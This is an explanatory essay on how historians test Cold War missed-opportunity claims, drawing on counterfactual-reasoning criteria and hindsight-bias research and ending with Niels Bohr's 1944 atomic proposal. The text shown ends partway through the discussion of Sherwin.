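# How Historians Judge Claims of Missed Opportunities in the Cold War

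## What a claim of a missed opportunity asserts and how it can be tested

The Cold War was the hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union, and between their alliances, that began soon after the Second World War and ended around 1990. It led to the division of Germany into two states and the building of tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Historians still disagree about whether the Cold War had to happen, or had to last as long as it did. Much of this disagreement is about particular moments when someone made a proposal and others did not pursue it.

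A claim of a missed opportunity asserts that a better outcome was attainable at a given moment and was lost because someone did not act. In May 1953, for example, two months after the death of the Soviet dictator Joseph Stalin, the British prime minister Winston Churchill called for a summit with the new leaders in Moscow, but none met that year. Stanke (2006), reviewing a book on Churchill by the historian Klaus Larres, notes that Larres considers the question of a "missed opportunity" from the American, German and Soviet sides.

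The best-known claims of this kind concern the years from 1944 to 1955, which ran in outline as follows.

- May to September 1944: The Danish physicist Niels Bohr meets Churchill and then President Franklin Roosevelt to argue for an early approach to Moscow about the atomic bomb. In September the two leaders agree to keep the project secret.
- July and August 1945: The United States tests an atomic bomb and drops two on Japan.
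- September 1945: Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, proposes that Washington approach Moscow directly about controlling the new weapon.
- June 1946: The United States presents the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. It is a scheme for international control, which in the language of the 1940s meant placing atomic energy under an international authority or binding inspection. The Soviet Union offers a rival plan, and the two sides never agree.
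- June 1948 to May 1949: Soviet forces blockade West Berlin.
- 1949: Western states found the NATO alliance, two German states come into being, and the Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- June 1950: North Korea invades South Korea.
- March 1952: Stalin's government sends the Western powers the Stalin Note, which proposes a united Germany outside any alliance.
- November 1952: The United States tests its first hydrogen bomb.
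- March to July 1953: Stalin dies, Churchill calls for a summit, Soviet troops put down a rising in East Germany, and an armistice halts the war in Korea.
- May 1955: West Germany joins NATO, and the Soviet Union and its allies found the Warsaw Pact. The four powers occupying Austria sign the Austrian State Treaty, which ends the occupation.
- July 1955: The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France meet in Geneva.

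### The parts of the claim

Take the claim about 1953 in its plainest form: if President Dwight Eisenhower had joined Churchill in meeting Stalin's successors that year, the Cold War would have eased much sooner. This is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if some past event had been different. Philosophers call the "if" part, here Eisenhower's agreement to a meeting, the antecedent. Whoever makes the claim is committed to five separate statements:

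1. A different act was open to the decision-maker. Eisenhower could have said yes.
2. The other side would have responded. The men in the Kremlin would have come to bargain.
3. Both sides could have accepted the same terms.
4. Each side could have carried those terms at home, against rivals, allies and legislatures.
5. The agreement would have lasted.

These statements call for different evidence, which is one reason arguments over missed opportunities last so long. Minutes and memoranda from Washington can show which options Eisenhower's advisers put before him and how near he came to choosing another. Historians need Soviet records to learn how Moscow would have responded, because the Washington documents contain only Western officials' guesses about that. If the two sides never negotiated, even a full set of Soviet records may not settle whether any terms would have been acceptable to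 both. No record can show whether an agreement would have lasted, so historians have to reason from how the same governments treated the agreements they did sign.

Even the seemingly modest claim that leaders could have acted differently can be hard to defend. Melvyn Leffler, an American historian of the Cold War, presents several junctures in that conflict as missed opportunities. A reviewer for the history site Not Even Past objects that Leffler also shows Soviet and American leaders so constrained by their own ideologies that they could hardly have acted otherwise. If they were that constrained, it is hard to see what opportunities they missed.

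### Strong and weak claims

A claim of a missed opportunity can mean two different things. The strong claim is that an agreement would probably have followed if the leaders had taken the chance. The weak claim is only that the chance was worth exploring, whether or not it would have led to an agreement.

The strong claim is much more demanding than it sounds, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that Eisenhower does say yes. Put the chance that Moscow then bargains seriously at 0.5. If it does, put the chance that the two sides find terms both can accept at 0.5 as well. Given such terms, let there be a 0.6 chance that both governments carry them at home, and given that, a 0.6 chance that the agreement lasts. The chance of the whole sequence is

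0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09.

Two of the four steps have even odds and two have better than even odds, yet the product is about one in eleven. The strong claim requires a product above 0.5, so if the four steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 0.84. A historian who considers each step "likely", meaning a probability of 0.8, gets a product of only 0.41.

The numbers are invented, but the rule for combining them is standard. Jack Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, writes of historical case studies that the probability of an outcome at the end of a causal chain is the product of the probabilities of the steps. Richard Ned Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, illustrates the rule with a deliberately far-fetched chain in which Mozart lives to sixty-five and Europe avoids both world wars as a result. If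 a chain has five steps, each with even odds, the probability of the outcome is about 0.03.

The multiplication is easy to misuse in two ways. First, each figure must be the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have already happened. A Soviet leadership that had come to bargain in earnest would be more likely than usual to accept terms the West could live with, so a critic who uses the general odds of East-West agreement will get a total that is too low. Second, Lebow warns that a low total does not show that the actual past was bound to happen, because any one detailed alternative is improbable. He therefore wants scholars to say whether they mean one specific alternative world, a set of worlds sharing some feature, or any world other than the real one. If three mutually exclusive settlements were possible in 1953, each with a chance of 0.09, the chance of getting one of them was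 0.27. "Some easing of tension" is easier to defend than "a united and neutral Germany by 1955", but it is also a weaker claim.

The weak claim can hold even if the chance of success was only 0.09. A probe, meaning a limited diplomatic step to find out whether the other side would bargain, can be worth making at long odds if it risks little. The weak claim therefore has to be tested against evidence of what the decision-makers knew or could have learned at the time, and what they had to lose by asking. Documents from Moscow showing that Stalin's heirs never meant to bargain would refute the strong claim about 1953 but not the weak one, since Eisenhower had not read those documents. Readers who have read them may find this hard to keep in mind, because people who know how events turned out tend to think the result was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

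The usual mistake is to show that Western governments never tested a Soviet offer and then conclude that the test would have succeeded. The first claim may well be true and damning, but it doesn't establish the second, which is stronger.

### Two definitions of a missed opportunity

Deborah Welch Larson's *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* (1997) defines a missed opportunity as a situation in which there was at least one alternative that the parties to a conflict "preferred or would have preferred to nonagreement". Nobody needs to have proposed the alternative. The phrase "would have preferred" also seems to include cases where a leader did not want a deal at the time but would have wanted one with a more accurate picture of the opponent.

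Larson developed this definition to argue against the Realists, scholars who explain the conduct of states by power and interest. What she calls hard-core Realists hold that states compete because their interests really do conflict, which means there are seldom opportunities to miss. Soft-core Realists blame the lack of any authority above states and the resulting uncertainty, but they allow that states can cooperate as long as each side reciprocates. Larson replies that states often fail to agree even when their preferences are compatible, because policy-makers misread the other side's motives and dismiss real offers out of distrust. She proposes a series of small agreements that let each side test the other's good faith at limited risk, or one-sided concessions within a consistent policy. She applied this argument to the superpowers in her book *Anatomy of Mistrust*. According to the bookseller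 Menrva Books, it examines five possible turning points and argues that Soviet and American goals were often complementary, so the two sides should have been able to agree.

Elie Podeh's *Chances for Peace* examines the circumstances of attempts at peace between Arabs and Israelis from the end of the First World War to 2008. According to a Miami Herald opinion piece on the book, *Please, no more missed opportunities*, Podeh sees an opportunity when somebody takes an initiative for peace and a significant event or process makes it possible for the other side to accept. Jensehaugen, who reviewed the book and found the scheme rather convincing, lists the three questions Podeh asks of each of his twenty-eight cases: whether the necessary conditions for a breakthrough existed, whether the opportunity was plausible, and whether it left a useful legacy. Podeh judges the conditions by the legitimacy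 of the leaders, their willingness to take bold steps, the trust between the parties, and the involvement of a third party.

Podeh (2023), in *Wars create opportunities for peaceful change*, an essay written during the Gaza war, says that most unseized chances were "not necessarily missed", because legitimate leaders, resolve, trust or outside support were lacking. Akiva Eldar, in *The Myth of the Missed Opportunity in Israeli-Arab Peace*, reported before Podeh's book appeared that 20 of the 30 initiatives then under study fell short of Podeh's requirements. Podeh also checks his variables against three successes. Before the Israeli-Egyptian treaty of 1979, both leaders had support at home and were willing to make large concessions, two earlier disengagement agreements had built some trust, and President Jimmy Carter mediated. Israel and Jordan trusted each other enough by 1994 to manage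 without a mediator, so Podeh evidently does not treat all four variables as necessary.

Larson's and Podeh's approaches differ most over distrust. Suppose that Eisenhower and the Soviet leaders had compatible aims in 1953 but neither side trusted the other. Larson would consider this a clear case of a missed opportunity, with distrust as the reason they missed it, because she asks whether a deal existed that both sides would have liked. Podeh would count the distrust as evidence against there having been much of an opportunity, because he takes it as given and asks whether these particular leaders could have reached a deal.

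Neither Larson nor Podeh requires evidence for everything the strong claim asserts. Larson's definition does not address whether leaders could have won support for the terms at home. Podeh's variable of legitimacy covers that, but he counts the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestinians in the 1990s as a chance seized, even though the parties, as he acknowledges, never fully implemented them. A Cold War historian who claims that an agreement in 1946 or 1953 would have changed the following decades must also show that it would have lasted, and neither Larson nor Podeh provides a test for that.

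### The case against counterfactuals, and the reply

Some historians would reject any claim of a missed opportunity because no one can know what did not happen. The diplomatic historian A. J. P. Taylor thought historians should never speculate about what might have happened. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott called counterfactual history "a monstrous incursion of science into the world of history", and E. H. Carr, a historian of Soviet Russia, dismissed such exercises as parlour games. Levy divides the complaint into three parts. The first is that the choice of turning point is arbitrary, since a writer can pick any moment and call it decisive. The second is that the account of what followed is speculative. The third is that the results are self-serving, because writers tend to find the alternative past that suits their politics.

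The charge of self-serving argument applies most strongly to claims of missed opportunities, because they usually accuse someone of having wasted a chance for peace. According to a review published by H-Soz-Kult, a German online forum for historians, German scholars fought repeatedly in the 1990s and early 2000s over the "missed opportunities" for German unification, but much less now seems to be at stake.

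Defenders of counterfactuals answer that historians cannot do without them. Saying that x caused y implies that y would probably not have happened without x. A historian who holds that mutual distrust caused the nuclear arms race is therefore also making a claim about what would have happened had there been less distrust. Levy notes an exception. Someone who says only that x was sufficient for y implies nothing about what would have happened without x, because another cause might have produced y. But explanations of wars and alliances rarely claim only that a cause was sufficient. Lebow points out that even Carr relied on a counterfactual when he wrote of Stalin hijacking the Bolshevik revolution, since this implied that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin.

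The reply applies to sceptics of missed opportunities as much as to believers. A historian who writes that there was no real chance in 1953 is claiming that little would have come of a summit if Eisenhower had gone to one. That is also a counterfactual, and it needs the same kind of evidence. The method does not favour people who think history could easily have gone otherwise, either. Levy cites Frank Harvey's study of a world in which Al Gore wins the 2000 American presidential election, which concludes that Gore would probably have gone to war in Iraq as George W. Bush did.

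The reply shows that the counterfactuals Carr called parlour games are unavoidable, but it doesn't make any particular one trustworthy. His complaint that people handle them badly more or less stands.

### Rules for judging a counterfactual

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin tried to answer that complaint with rules. The opening chapter of the volume they edited, *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), sets out six criteria, which later writers have mostly adopted with changes.

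| Criterion | What it requires | Cold War illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Name the antecedent, the outcome and the path between them | "More flexibility in 1952 would have helped" fails. "A four-power conference in 1952 would have led to all-German elections" can at least be argued about. |
| Cotenability | The imagined change must be compatible with everything else the argument assumes | A President Nixon hawkish enough to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 would probably have rescued the American-backed landing there in 1961, leaving no communist Cuba to arm (Lebow's example). |
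| Minimal rewrite | Alter as little of the known historical record as possible | Stalin's death a year earlier is a small change. A Soviet Union that was democratic by 1945 would have altered too much else (Levy's example). |
| Consistency with theory | The reasoning must agree with well-established theoretical laws | "A firmer Kennedy would have kept the missiles out of Cuba" assumes that shows of resolve deter. |
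| Consistency with statistics | The reasoning must agree with well-established statistical generalisations | A claim that an atomic treaty of 1946 would have held should fit the general record of how long such treaties last. |
| Projectability | The generalisation must yield predictions about new cases, which could prove it wrong | If the prospect of neutrality moved Moscow over Austria, the same reasoning should predict its conduct elsewhere. |

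Lebow thinks many such rules are unrealistic or too strict, especially the demand that a counterfactual agree with theory, because fifty years of intensive research on international politics have produced no established laws. Agreement with a popular theory can also make a bad counterfactual look respectable. Former officials and many scholars repeated the claim about a firmer Kennedy for years without evidence because it matched what they believed about deterrence. Soviet evidence that came out under Mikhail Gorbachev suggested the opposite: the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent the missiles in secret because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the American navy would stop an open shipment. Lebow adds that the most believable turning points are often accidents, such as an illness or an undelivered message, which no theory of politics predicts.

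Lebow's own list has eight criteria. It keeps clarity, cotenability and the minimal-rewrite rule but relaxes the demand for theory, so that scholars need only state which theories or findings they are relying on. He admits that his rules can eliminate poor counterfactuals but cannot prove good ones. Levy is less willing to give up theory, since without it nothing limits the stories a writer can tell, and he accepts contingent generalisations where laws are missing. For judging claims about 1944 or 1953, Levy's compromise seems more useful. Lebow is right about the laws, but a historian who says how Moscow would have responded is relying on some general view of Soviet conduct and ought to show that it holds in cases we can observe.

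Lebow also distinguishes two kinds of imagined past. In a "plausible" world, readers can accept the change as possible for its time, and in a "miracle" world they cannot. The political scientist John Mueller imagined a Cold War without nuclear weapons to ask whether the bomb had kept the peace. Lebow classes this as a miracle world because it would mean undoing a century of science and politics. Miracle worlds can help test theories, but a missed opportunity must have been possible at the time, so Levy places missed opportunities among the plausible worlds. A claim that Eisenhower missed a chance in 1953 must therefore describe something he could have done then.

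Lebow requires both a believable antecedent and a real probability that the change would have produced the outcome. An act that is easy to imagine may still not be a small change. Levy holds that the closer a leader came to making another choice, the less of the history has to be changed. If a message went astray, imagining that it arrived changes very little. If leaders passed over an option because they thought it would do more harm than good, or would ruin them politically, the historian has to change their beliefs or their situation as well as their decision. Eisenhower could have said yes to Churchill in one letter, but whether that would have been a small change depends on why he did not write it.

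Levy's revised list includes two further tests of whether an agreement would have lasted. The first is nearness in time, because the longer the chain of events from antecedent to outcome, the less anyone can say about the outcome. The second is whether later events, which he calls redirecting counterfactuals, would have pushed history back onto its old course. His example is the 1965 attack on the American base at Pleiku, which people often cite as a cause of escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars; if you miss one, another will come along shortly." An atomic agreement in 1946 would likewise have had to survive or prevent the Berlin blockade and the invasion of South Korea.

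Finally, Levy insists that historians should compare a counterfactual with its strongest rival and judge both by the same rules. For the summit of 1953, the rival might be that a meeting would have divided the Western allies, delayed West German rearmament and drawn no concession from Moscow. A historian who has compared the claim only with what happened, and not with this rival, has not yet tested it.

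## How knowing the outcome distorts judgement of the past

A historian who weighs a summit in 1953 against the strongest alternative has to estimate how probable each was, already knowing that no summit took place that year and that the Cold War continued for over three decades afterwards. Hindsight bias affects such estimates. The first experiments to measure it used a small colonial war that few participants could have known much about.

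### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran these experiments with students in Israel and published them in 1975 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Each student read a short passage on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but fought well in their own mountains, while the older British commanders had learned to fight on the plains. One group of students was not told how the war ended. Four other groups were each told that a different one of four possible endings had happened, so three of these groups received a false report. Every student then estimated the probability of all four endings based on the passage.

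| Ending | Students told nothing | Students told that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (what really happened) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff repeated the exercise with other students and other events, including a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967. This gave 24 comparisons like the four in the table. In all 24, students who believed the reported ending had happened judged it likelier than the other students did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Being told that an ending had happened roughly doubled the odds that students gave it.

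Being told who won also changed which facts students thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point relevance scale, students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

Some of this could be sensible learning. Hearing that the Gurkhas won teaches someone something about mountain warfare, and Fischhoff concedes that nobody can prove a probability wrong for an event that happens once. His next two experiments deal with most of that objection by showing that people could not set the knowledge aside even when asked to. In the first, he told new groups of students an ending and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated the probability of that ending 9.2 points too high. In the second, he told other students the ending and asked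 them to guess the answers of students elsewhere who had not known it, and the gap was 8.7 points.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found the same thing in people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Richard Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, they asked people how likely various results were, such as a meeting with Mao Zedong. According to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, 119 people judged 15 possible results. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the participants tried to recall the probabilities they had given. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to results they believed had happened, and lower ones to results they believed had not. The Center uses the study to explain why intelligence analysts so seldom feel surprised.

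Fischhoff argues that people immediately absorb the outcome into everything else they know about the event, so they do not notice that it has changed anything. He compares reasoning back from a known ending to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the wrong turns that someone starting at the entrance might have taken.

### How large the bias is

Later researchers have measured the bias many times. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average gap of 0.39 standard deviations between people who know the outcome and people who don't, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. A correlation of 0.17 equals a gap of about 0.35 standard deviations, so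 the two results are similar. A gap of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than about 65 per cent of those who don't know it do.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have given mixed results. The research network FORRT lists three in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in its atlas of replications. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, though their combined comparisons gave an effect of 0.12. FORRT also lists a failed replication by Pinto (2024), but Pinto's report and Seda's describe their main result in nearly the same words, so they may share data.

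The direction of the effect therefore seems more certain than its size. Results from students may also not apply equally to historians. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for general-knowledge questions than for real events or case histories, and Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that the effect varied with people's familiarity with the task. We can't use these studies to calculate how far a professional historian's judgement of 1953 is off.

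### How hindsight hides chances and sharpens blame

Most of the Cold War cases ended without agreement, and hindsight makes that outcome look more likely than it was. Suppose that well-informed people at the time gave a negotiation a 30 per cent chance of success, so that the odds of failure were 7 to 3. If news of the failure doubles those odds, as in Fischhoff's experiments, they become 14 to 3, and the chance of success seems to have been about 18 per cent. The estimate has fallen without any new evidence about the negotiation itself. Knowing the outcome also changes which evidence seems relevant. A historian who knows that Germany stayed divided until 1990 will find plenty in the record that points towards division, and may pass over the memoranda of officials who expected something else.

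The same knowledge can also help those who say that leaders threw a chance away. Fischhoff points out that observers who second-guess a decision-maker with hindsight see bad luck as incompetence or folly. The nuclear arms race happened, so the people who warned of it in 1944 and 1945 now look clearly right, and the officials who disregarded them look obtuse. The weak claim is especially open to this error because it rests on what leaders could have known. Hindsight can therefore lead some historians to conclude that nothing could have been done and others that any sensible person would have done it, and some readers believe both.

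### How imagination invents chances

Imagining in detail how things might have gone otherwise is an obvious way to counter a sense of inevitability, but detail makes a story more convincing while making it less probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed this with professional analysts at a forecasting congress in 1982. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations that year. The typical answer was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. But every case in which both happen is also a case of suspension, so the two together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier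 to picture.

People also judge a possibility as more likely when it is divided into parts. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58 per cent. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73 per cent. Naming a part brings it to mind, so people give it more weight than when it was an unnamed part of the whole.

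The missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States found Soviet missiles in Cuba, makes a good worked example. Imagine a historian who is asked how likely it was, on 20 October, that the crisis would end peacefully. The historian says 0.70, and so gives 0.30 to all the more violent endings together. Now divide those endings into three that cannot overlap:

- fighting in the Caribbean only, without nuclear weapons: 0.20
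- fighting that spreads beyond the Caribbean, without nuclear weapons: 0.15
- any use of nuclear weapons: 0.10

Each answer seems moderate, but the parts add up to 0.45, although the historian gave the whole only 0.30. With the 0.70 for peace, the total is 1.15, and probabilities that cover every possibility must add up to 1. The arithmetic doesn't show which figure is wrong. The historian may have exaggerated the parts, or may have set the whole too low by forgetting some of the ways a war could have started. Dividing every figure by 1.15 brings the total back to 1, with 0.61 for peace and 0.39 for violence, but it only spreads the error across all the figures.

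These figures are invented, but *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) reports the pattern among experts. Tetlock and Lebow asked specialists in world politics to estimate how the chances of a peaceful ending and of the more violent endings changed over the days of the crisis. When the specialists judged the violent endings as one group, the two probabilities added up to only slightly more than 1. When they judged narrower scenarios, defined by where the fighting took place, how many people died and whether anyone used nuclear weapons, the combined probability of violence rose and the totals went well above 1. Tetlock and Lebow saw a similar effect when they asked experts about the rise of the West and the ways it might not have happened.

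The size of the effect depended on experts' need for closure, a preference for firm answers and simple explanations over open questions. Experts who scored low, the more open-minded ones, raised their probabilities most as the scenarios multiplied and gave the least coherent totals. Those who scored high resisted the scenarios because they were surer of the general laws they used to explain the past. Tetlock and Lebow saw a danger in both habits. Experts who trust a theory may consider only the alternative pasts it allows, which leaves the theory untested, while those who trust their imagination can end up giving alternative pasts probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent.

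Small errors of either kind matter a great deal for the strong claim because it depends on several steps. In the previous section, the steps for 1953 had probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.09. The product falls to 0.04 if hindsight lowers each estimate by 0.1, and rises to about 0.18 if vivid imagination raises each by 0.1. Two historians who made these opposite errors would differ by only 0.2 on each step, but their estimates of the overall probability would differ more than fourfold.

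### How experts treat near misses

Tetlock had already studied how experts react to close-call counterfactuals, which are claims that a small change would have altered the course of events. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), he reports two studies of professional observers of world politics. In one, the experts tended to reject a close call if it threatened the theory they used to explain the past. For instance, someone who credits nuclear deterrence with keeping the peace has a motive to deny that the Cold War nearly became a nuclear war.

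The other study was about failed forecasts, and here the experts readily accepted close calls. Those who had predicted that the Communist Party would keep its hold on the Soviet Union pointed out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly worked. Those who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point. The paper's subtitle summarizes the attitude as "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right". Experts who scored high on need for closure showed both habits most strongly.

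A missed-opportunity claim can easily become a defence of this kind. Someone who believes that patient diplomacy works, and who faces a decade in which it achieved little, can say that it would have worked in 1953 if Eisenhower had tried it. This may be true, but it protects the belief from contrary evidence, which is a reason to examine the claim more closely. Sceptics who believe that the rivalry between the two powers left no room for a settlement have the opposite problem, because a real near miss in 1953 would count against their view.

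New documents do not necessarily settle such disputes. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999), Tetlock gave experts invented reports of archival discoveries and varied what the discoveries showed. The experts judged the research more harshly when its findings contradicted their views. Arguments about Stalin's intentions in 1952 are at risk of the same bias because they depend heavily on Soviet papers that became available decades later.

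### Remedies and how well they work

Telling people about hindsight bias, the easiest remedy, does not work. *I knew it all along* recounts that when Fischhoff tried it in 1977, the bias persisted in people who had learned about it and been told to avoid it. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives might do some good.

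One way historians limit this distortion is to date each piece of evidence twice, by when someone wrote it and by when the decision-maker could have read it. They therefore don't judge Eisenhower's good sense by a Kremlin memorandum that Western readers first saw in the 1990s. Dates also separate what a diplomat wrote at the time from what the same diplomat remembered afterwards. The study of Nixon's visits gives a good reason to prefer what was written at the time, because people's memories of their own forecasts had shifted within months.

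Historians need more than willpower to reconstruct what leaders knew, as the students who tried to forget the ending of the Gurkha war showed. In *Thinking in Time*, a guide for officials on using history, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May (1986) recommend writing down what is known, unclear and presumed. A historian can make the same lists for a past date from the papers that had reached the leader by then. The method is sensible, but the case that it reduces hindsight bias rests more on good reasoning than on experiments.

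Arguing for the opposite outcome has better support as a way to reduce hindsight bias. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, gave people the results of scientific experiments and asked some of them how they would have explained the opposite result. This made the real result seem less inevitable, though some of the bias remained. Hal Arkes and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, gave neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Those who had to write down a reason for each diagnosis were less swayed by hearing which one was correct.

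But when Guilbault and colleagues pooled the evidence, they found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not, on the whole, show smaller effects than the others. That comparison probably combines useless warnings with more demanding exercises, and it compares different studies with one another, so it doesn't refute the two experiments. It does suggest that a remedy may do little even if it sounds reasonable.

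Arguing the opposite can also make people overrate the alternatives they imagine, an effect that Tetlock and Lebow measured. Someone who doubts that an opportunity was missed in 1953 and writes out five ways a summit could have succeeded will become less sure that it had to fail, but may then overrate all five. It helps to give the actual course of events and every alternative a probability, and to check that the probabilities add up to 1. Tetlock and Belkin's criteria, such as cotenability, then help to discard scenarios that contradict themselves.

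Evidence about the particular case is the best protection against inventing missed opportunities. Bet On It's *Tetlock and Counter-factual History*, a blog post, accepts that Tetlock's work exposes serious pitfalls but defends some counterfactuals that have such evidence behind them. The blogger argues that if Lenin had died early in 1917, his followers would not have overthrown the Russian government, and, after decades of studying the period, knows of no other party that seriously considered such a coup. The argument depends on how well historians know the rival parties' plans. By the same standard, someone who thinks Moscow would have bargained in 1953 should be able to name the officials there who wanted to and show what terms they had in mind.

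A newer proposal borrows from the social sciences. Varnum, Hutcherson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predicting The Past* that historians should make explicit predictions about the past and test them, which few have done. A historian who believes that Stalin's heirs were ready to make a deal could write down, before a closed file opens, what the file should contain if they were and what it should contain if they were not. Hindsight would still influence the prediction, because the historian knows how the Cold War went. But a written prediction would make it much harder to claim afterwards that everyone had expected what the file showed.

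## Niels Bohr's 1944 proposal to tell Stalin about the bomb

Niels Bohr, one of the leading physicists of the century, wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the atomic bomb before it was ready. He warned in writing at the time that they could lose the opportunity by waiting, so his version of the missed-opportunity claim did not depend on hindsight. Hindsight is more likely to have influenced later versions, because historians wrote them during the arms race that Bohr had predicted.

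Bohr escaped from German-occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and came to England, where the government told him about the secret Anglo-American bomb project. He spent the first weeks of 1944 at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory designing the bomb. Aaserud (2006) recounts in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* that Bohr wanted the Soviet Union to learn of the bomb before anyone used it. He feared that a surprise would destroy whatever trust existed between the allies and make it much harder to negotiate international control after the war.

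### Why Bohr wanted to ask early

Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) includes long passages from a memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt, dated 3 July 1944, and from a supplement dated 24 March 1945. He started from the view that nobody could keep the bomb to themselves for long, because the project had proved smaller than expected and its scientists kept finding easier ways to make the materials. He warned that without an agreement on control, any temporary lead might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security".

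Bohr thought the usual kinds of arms control would not be enough, because a country could prepare a bomb in secret. Governments would have to open their industrial and military plants to inspection, and none would do so without a guarantee of security in return. He thought the powers could find out whether the others were sincere only by asking what each would concede.

Timing mattered greatly to Bohr because in 1944 the three powers were allies and none of them had the weapon, so an American president who raised the subject would be consulting a partner. In the 1945 supplement, Bohr warned that once rival preparations were well advanced, the same approach would look like "an attempt at coercion", which no great nation would accept.

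Bohr suggested a small first step. Scientists who had known each other before the war might make "preliminary and non-committal contact", and governments need only ask what each would do if atomic physics fulfilled its promise. The case for this probe is the weak claim, but Bohr also made the strong one, writing that "an understanding could hardly fail to result" once the partners had had time to consider what refusing would mean.

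### From the White House to Hyde Park

Early in 1944 Bohr explained his ideas to Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and old friend of Roosevelt's who had learned of the project independently. Frankfurter then discussed them with the president for an hour and a half. According to Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, Frankfurter reported that the problem "worried [Roosevelt] to death" and that Bohr could tell "our friends in London" that the president was eager to explore safeguards.

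Bohr took this message to Churchill on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings. Aaserud calls the meeting a disaster. Churchill talked about other matters with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr, who was known for his "inarticulate whisper", hardly got to explain himself. In a letter six days later, *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (Bohr, 1944), he passed on the president's hopes and wrote of a possible competition over the weapon and the need for control, but he did not mention the Soviet Union. The passages he later published from his July memorandum do not mention it either, so a reader who did not already know what he was proposing could easily have missed the proposal.

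Roosevelt received Bohr on 26 August and seemed to agree with him. On 7 September Bohr wrote to thank the president and warned that any news of the American work that had leaked had probably spurred similar efforts elsewhere. *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985), published in a Soviet physics journal, reproduces the letter.

Less than two weeks later, Churchill and Roosevelt met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled an aide-mémoire, a short record of their agreement. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944) reproduces Churchill's copy. The two leaders rejected the suggestion that "the world should be informed" in order to reach an international agreement on control. The matter was to remain secret, and they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". They also wanted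 enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to stop him leaking information, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill told Cherwell that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, argued in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that Roosevelt and Churchill had rejected something Bohr never proposed. Bohr wanted a private talk with Stalin, and a public announcement only after the powers had reached some understanding. Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, had also misunderstood him. After discussing Bohr with Roosevelt and Cherwell on 22 September, Bush (1944) recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference* his impression that Bohr favoured immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and British and American control of the bomb after the war.

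A clearer explanation from Bohr would probably not have changed the decision. Churchill already suspected that Bohr was a risk with the Russians, and a plain proposal to inform Stalin would have alarmed him more.

### Could Roosevelt have made the approach?

Martin Sherwin's *A World Destroyed* (1975) sets out the missed-opportunity claim at length. According to a 1976 review in The New York Review of Books, Sherwin argues that American leaders lost a realistic chance of international control of the bomb after the war because they would not confide in Moscow during it. In his view, giving Moscow a general idea of the project, without scientific secrets, would have been enough.

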